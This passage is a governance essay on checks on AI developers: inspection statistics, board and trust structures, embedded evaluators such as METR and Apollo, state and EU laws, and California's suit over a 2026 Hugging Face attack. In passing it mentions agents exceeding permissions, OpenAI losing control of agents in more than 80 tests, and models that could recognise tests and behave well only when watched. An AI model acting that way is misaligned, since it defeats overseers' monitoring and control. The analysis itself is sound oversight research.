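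Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because a threat changes who volunteers. A manager who has just received a warning may sign up to placate the agency, while one who signs up unprompted is more likely to want the programme. Frequent inspections help a manager who wants the programme, because her environmental staff can point to the next visit when they ask for money and her competitors face the same costs.

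Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through, so the companies that most need to change would be the least likely to do so voluntarily. Short and Toffel therefore conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The facilities chose whether to make the promise, and regulators chose whom to inspect, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, Short and Toffel compared facilities that had all made the same kind of commitment, much like AI developers with similar safety frameworks. If their result carries over, a framework would restrain a developer more when an agency regularly inspects the whole industry. The result could also explain the events of 2026 as the combined effect of safety staff and outside pressure. OpenAI's staff had rules and test results before July,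 and the scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack may have made leaders more willing to act on them.

AI developers don't yet have an equivalent of the clean-air inspector. The facilities under clean-air inspection had to meet specific legal limits, and an official could compare a company's own report with an independent measurement. They could also expect another inspection even if nothing had gone wrong. AI developers get attention from the press and occasional hearings for a few weeks after an accident.

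### Rare accidents and few companies

Even if inspection reduces serious AI accidents as much as it reduced injuries in California, researchers may never be able to measure the effect. Suppose a government inspects one group of companies and leaves a similar group alone, and that accidents happen independently of one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of *r* at the usual level of statistical significance, the uninspected group must have roughly

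7.84 × (2 − *r*) / *r*²

accidents. Imagine six developers, three in each group, and one serious accident per company per year without inspection. The uninspected group would then have three accidents a year.

| Reduction caused by inspection | Accidents needed in the uninspected group | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | About 1,850 | About 616 |
| 25% | About 220 | About 73 |
| 50% | About 47 | About 16 |

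So failing to detect a benefit in AI would be very weak evidence that there was none. The same is true of internal safety work, since a company that has had no catastrophe for five years may have excellent safety staff or may have been lucky.

Aviation and factory regulators partly solve this problem by counting near misses, and AI companies could do the same. If each company's monitors recorded 1,000 cases a year of agents exceeding their permissions, the uninspected group would produce 3,000, and a 9% difference would in theory be detectable in about seven months. In practice it would take longer because such cases aren't independent. A single fault can lead hundreds of agents to break the same rule on the same day, as happened in July 2026. Preventing near misses also may not prevent catastrophes if the two have different causes.

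Companies would also control how many violations are recorded. An inspected company might improve its monitoring and record more violations, so it would look worse while becoming safer. A company that wanted better figures could monitor less. Gujarat's repeat measurements suggest having an outside team run the same monitoring on a random sample of each company's activity.

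## Boards, outside evaluators and laws as checks on AI developers

An outside team can repeat a company's measurements only if somebody can make the company give it access. Directors, evaluators and governments each have some power to do that. They can also fail as a safety team can, by making a company look supervised without changing what it does. The test of influence therefore applies to them too, but here the rival explanation for a change in the company's behavior is the work of its own safety staff instead of outside pressure.

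### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and the directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Sam Altman had helped design this arrangement to protect the company from market pressure. On 17 November four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed him as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

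The directors had the legal power to do this, but other people controlled what the company needed to survive. Microsoft supplied its computing power and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned and brought him back. Many of them owned shares, whose value depended on the company staying intact. Even Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed the letter. Altman returned after five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

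The letter met every condition in Hirschman's model of voice, because the staff had a good alternative, they would have left together, and the company could not have replaced them. A board with a successor ready and a documented reason might have held out longer, but it would still have needed most of the staff to accept its decision.

It is also unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But a law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal came close to passing the test for five days, because it was costly and commercial interest can't explain it, but its lasting effect was a board more acceptable to investors.

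### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, but they let it go ahead after OpenAI agreed to conditions.

Under those conditions, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but isn't a member.

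The committee can therefore veto releases, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do, and its members don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs. It is less independent of the company's other directors. When the new structure began, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's, so the foundation's board was largely supervising its own members.

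There is no public record of the committee using its veto. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and the company didn't attribute it to the committee. An unused veto can still work, because managers may drop a plan they expect the committee to reject. But outsiders would also see no vetoes if managers had no reason to worry about the committee. The committee's minutes, or a list of launches that changed after it asked questions, would help outsiders tell which is happening.

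The conditions may not last, either. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested members" whose power to select directors would grow until they chose a majority of the company's board. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust write that it would bring together experts in AI and ethics. When OpenAI's board collapsed, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

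*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers, and that Anthropic hadn't shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The law paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) calls the investors' power to fire the trust a "kill switch" and argues that there are good reasons to have one. Its main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by selling the local business to an Israeli licensee, who kept selling there. The paper argues that guardians who can override investors may harm those investors and achieve the opposite of their mission. One ice-cream company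 is weak evidence about AI developers, but the case does show that a guardian can win a vote without controlling the outcome.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its listing documents divide power among five kinds of share.

| Who holds the shares | Class | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, jointly | F | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
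| Other employees | E | Votes on a few special matters |
| Business partners | N | Almost none |
| The public and other ordinary shareholders | A | Together, 49.9% on general matters |

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to appoint directors who were willing to do it. The founders might then resist. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If that is right, Anthropic's share structure lets employees do by voting something like what OpenAI's staff did with their letter, when they had to threaten to destroy the company to get their way. The arrangement protects the trust from outside investors far better than it protects the public from Anthropic's own leaders and staff.

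KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's financial commitments would also make it harder for its directors to slow down. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and related infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, equal to more than half the cash and short-term investments the company held in September. If the board stopped training for a year, the company would still owe the money and would have less income to pay it with.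 Nobody has reported the trust forcing a costly decision on the company, so its influence hasn't yet been demonstrated.

### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, companies could often decide what their outside evaluators published. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post (METR, 2026). Outside reviewers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

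METR now has much better terms at Anthropic. CNA reports that the company announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to its own risk assessors' access. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can require them to remove only information in narrow categories specified beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed information, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

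Few evaluators have such freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. So far METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

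METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic openly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, imprecise staff survey. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the newer one. If METR's comments prompted those revisions, METR did influence Anthropic, though it changed a document rather than a model or a training plan.

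### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts and could not take their OpenAI devices off the premises. They found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals.

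On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements that gave each of four organisations a different task.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, records and staff; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest run of reinforcement learning, and later test the monitoring again | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
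| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Apollo can test claims, such as whether training rewarded a model for undermining its developers, by comparing training records with the model's behaviour. It must say which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot.

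The assessors still have less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Those messages might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to put in a formal report.

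OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but METR had been inside Anthropic for a month on broader terms. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

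An assessment can be useful even if some of it stays secret. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can inspect sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing its methods. Apollo Research (2026) adds that outsiders need deeper access as models learn to recognise tests, because a deceptive model could behave well while it knows it is being watched. These arguments support giving assessors access to training records and model internals, even if readers never see them, but they don't support letting the company choose which employees the assessors meet.

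Goodfire's independence is the hardest to assess. thezvi thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release or a training run. Evaluators get results by telling someone who can act. The clearest result so far is that OpenAI fixed faults in its monitoring (level 1 on the five-level scale). Evaluators' reports can also change what employees do. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack helped persuade Jacob Coxon to resign from Anthropic.

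### What the laws require

California's SB 53 was the first American state law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill with safety and testing obligations.

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing. The largest must publish a safety framework, follow it, and give the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

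| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Not under the act itself, though developers must document their safety work |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
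| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Wiblin lists it with the California and New York laws among the main state measures on AI, which together cover matters such as safety plans, incident reports and independent evaluation.

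California, New York and the EU all let a developer train and release a model without asking for approval. The European Commission has the strongest power to intervene afterwards, since it can restrict a dangerous model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't specify what they should be. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training. Edelman and her colleagues found something similar in employment law, where regulated organisations helped to define compliance. Still, a safety employee who discovers that a launch would skip a required test can now tell her manager that it would be illegal.

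### Whom the laws protect for speaking up

SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the statute. The protection covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it might not cover a researcher like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff, but mainly when they report something illegal, and dangerous AI research may be legal.

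SB 53's protection also depends on whom employees tell. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would be little help to someone like the researcher whom OpenAI dismissed, by his account, over his communications with METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep whoever uses it informed about the investigation.

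New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. European rules are broader and protect contractors, job applicants and former employees who report breaches of the AI Act. They can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger to the public is imminent.

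### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far came on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

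The state made two claims against OpenAI, neither directly under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI broke California's law on unfair business practices, partly by misleading people about its safety, and that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. A prosecutor evidently doesn't need a special AI law to bring a case, but under general laws a judge has to decide what counts as adequate testing.

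Civil penalties may be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and that OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The court could find many more violations if it counted by the number of people OpenAI had misled.

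The rest of the request could cost OpenAI far more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. An order about how OpenAI tests and trains models would be a level 4 change (what is trained and how fast), and this time the cause would be easy to identify. No court had ruled on the claims when the case was filed, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day.

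### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. ITPro takes this as an admission that political pressure made OpenAI act, whereas thezvi thinks nobody was forcing it to. The accord can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had promised evaluators 17 days before he signed it, though it may have made that promise harder to abandon. It also gave OpenAI a lower standard to meet. The accord calls for independent assessments, whereas Altman had promised access like an employee's, and OpenAI's announcement mentions only the accord.

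### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic says that it wants regulation, but in the autumn of 2026 critics learned that it had been privately circulating a draft federal bill that would make a dangerous AI project hard to stop. Wiblin sets out how it would work:

1. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve a detailed case personally and take it to one federal court in Washington.
2. The government would have to prove an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that nothing less restrictive would work.
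3. The judge would decide without deferring to the government's experts.
4. An order to stop would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it.

Pausing a training run for six months would take about four successful cases. Wiblin also doubts that the draft's phrase "present or impending" danger would cover a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year.

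The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation, which would cancel most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The leaked text listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those that states would lose, but didn't connect that clause to the rest. Wiblin worries that one official who refused to act could then block every attempt to stop a developer. To prevent this, he suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

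Anthropic had reason to fear giving the federal government broad discretion. The Trump administration had tried to blacklist the company earlier in the year for refusing to relax its limits on military use, and Wiblin accepts that hostile officials could extract political concessions if they had the power to halt training. That risk would justify requiring strict proof and an independent judge, but it isn't a reason for California to lose its own laws.

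After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but put this down to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether developers can shut down their models. Wiblin's main objection still stood when he wrote, because Anthropic hadn't offered to let states themselves halt the training or use of a model. Wiblin is an advocate and his summary is hostile, but under the terms he describes, a developer would usually decide for itself whether to continue, whatever Anthropic intended.

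### What insiders and outsiders need from each other

Outside checks depend on information from inside the company. Sutskever has testified that he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo before they dismissed Altman, much of it based on material from another executive. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. In both cases, outsiders could act on a problem only because someone inside had noticed it and written it down. This is a practical reason to want good safety staff, even if they can't restrain their own company.

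Staff need outsiders because leaders can ignore a warning that has no consequences, and outsiders need staff to help them find violations. Suppose a company could save $10 million by skipping a safeguard that the law requires. The authorities have a 2% chance of finding out if employees are afraid to speak, and a 20% chance if employees can report safely. The lower fine below is California's maximum. The higher one is 3% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic reportedly earned in 2025, which is roughly what European law would allow for a company of that size.

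| Fine | Expected cost if employees are afraid | Expected cost if employees can report |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| $138 million | $2.8 million | $27.6 million |

Only the large fine combined with safe reporting costs the company more than the $10 million it saved. California has the reporting channel but not the large fine. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. The example leaves out bad press, lawsuits and resignations, which can cost a company more than a fine but also depend on someone revealing the problem.

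### The case against outside control

Outside evaluators may not be able to learn enough about an AI company to check it properly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

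Apollo Research accepts that developers will always know more about their own training runs than outside evaluators do, but argues that evaluators can specialise in detecting deceptive models and apply what they learn at several companies. That works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry, and it would make a few small organisations responsible for checking every developer.

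Those organisations can also grow too close to the companies. They need access, which a developer can withhold from an evaluator it finds difficult, and the Gujarat experiment showed the risk of letting a company pick and pay its own examiner. Even a scrupulous evaluator adds to a company's reputation. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it hoped inviting outside experts would "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. METR's staff have worried publicly about accidentally lending companies credibility, because people might assume that METR officially oversees the companies and would raise the alarm about anything serious.

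Governments are also slow. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and by then OpenAI had paused and resumed training twice. New York's law will take effect almost six months after the attack. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported, though its rules for the most capable general-purpose models are separate. Safety staff can stop a dangerous test the same afternoon if their company lets them. Slowness is a better argument for keeping capable people inside companies than for doing without laws, because a law passed in advance can influence a decision that prosecutors would be too late to stop.

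Political misuse is harder to guard against, because a government strong enough to stop a dangerous model can also punish a company it dislikes. Requiring strict proof of danger protects developers from this, but it also makes real dangers harder to stop. Wiblin would rather leave more of the power with the states, partly because he fears what would happen if the people who control the armed forces and intelligence services also controlled AI companies. This would make it harder for a hostile president to use AI regulation against companies, but a developer might have to satisfy several state governments at once, any of which could have its own political motives.
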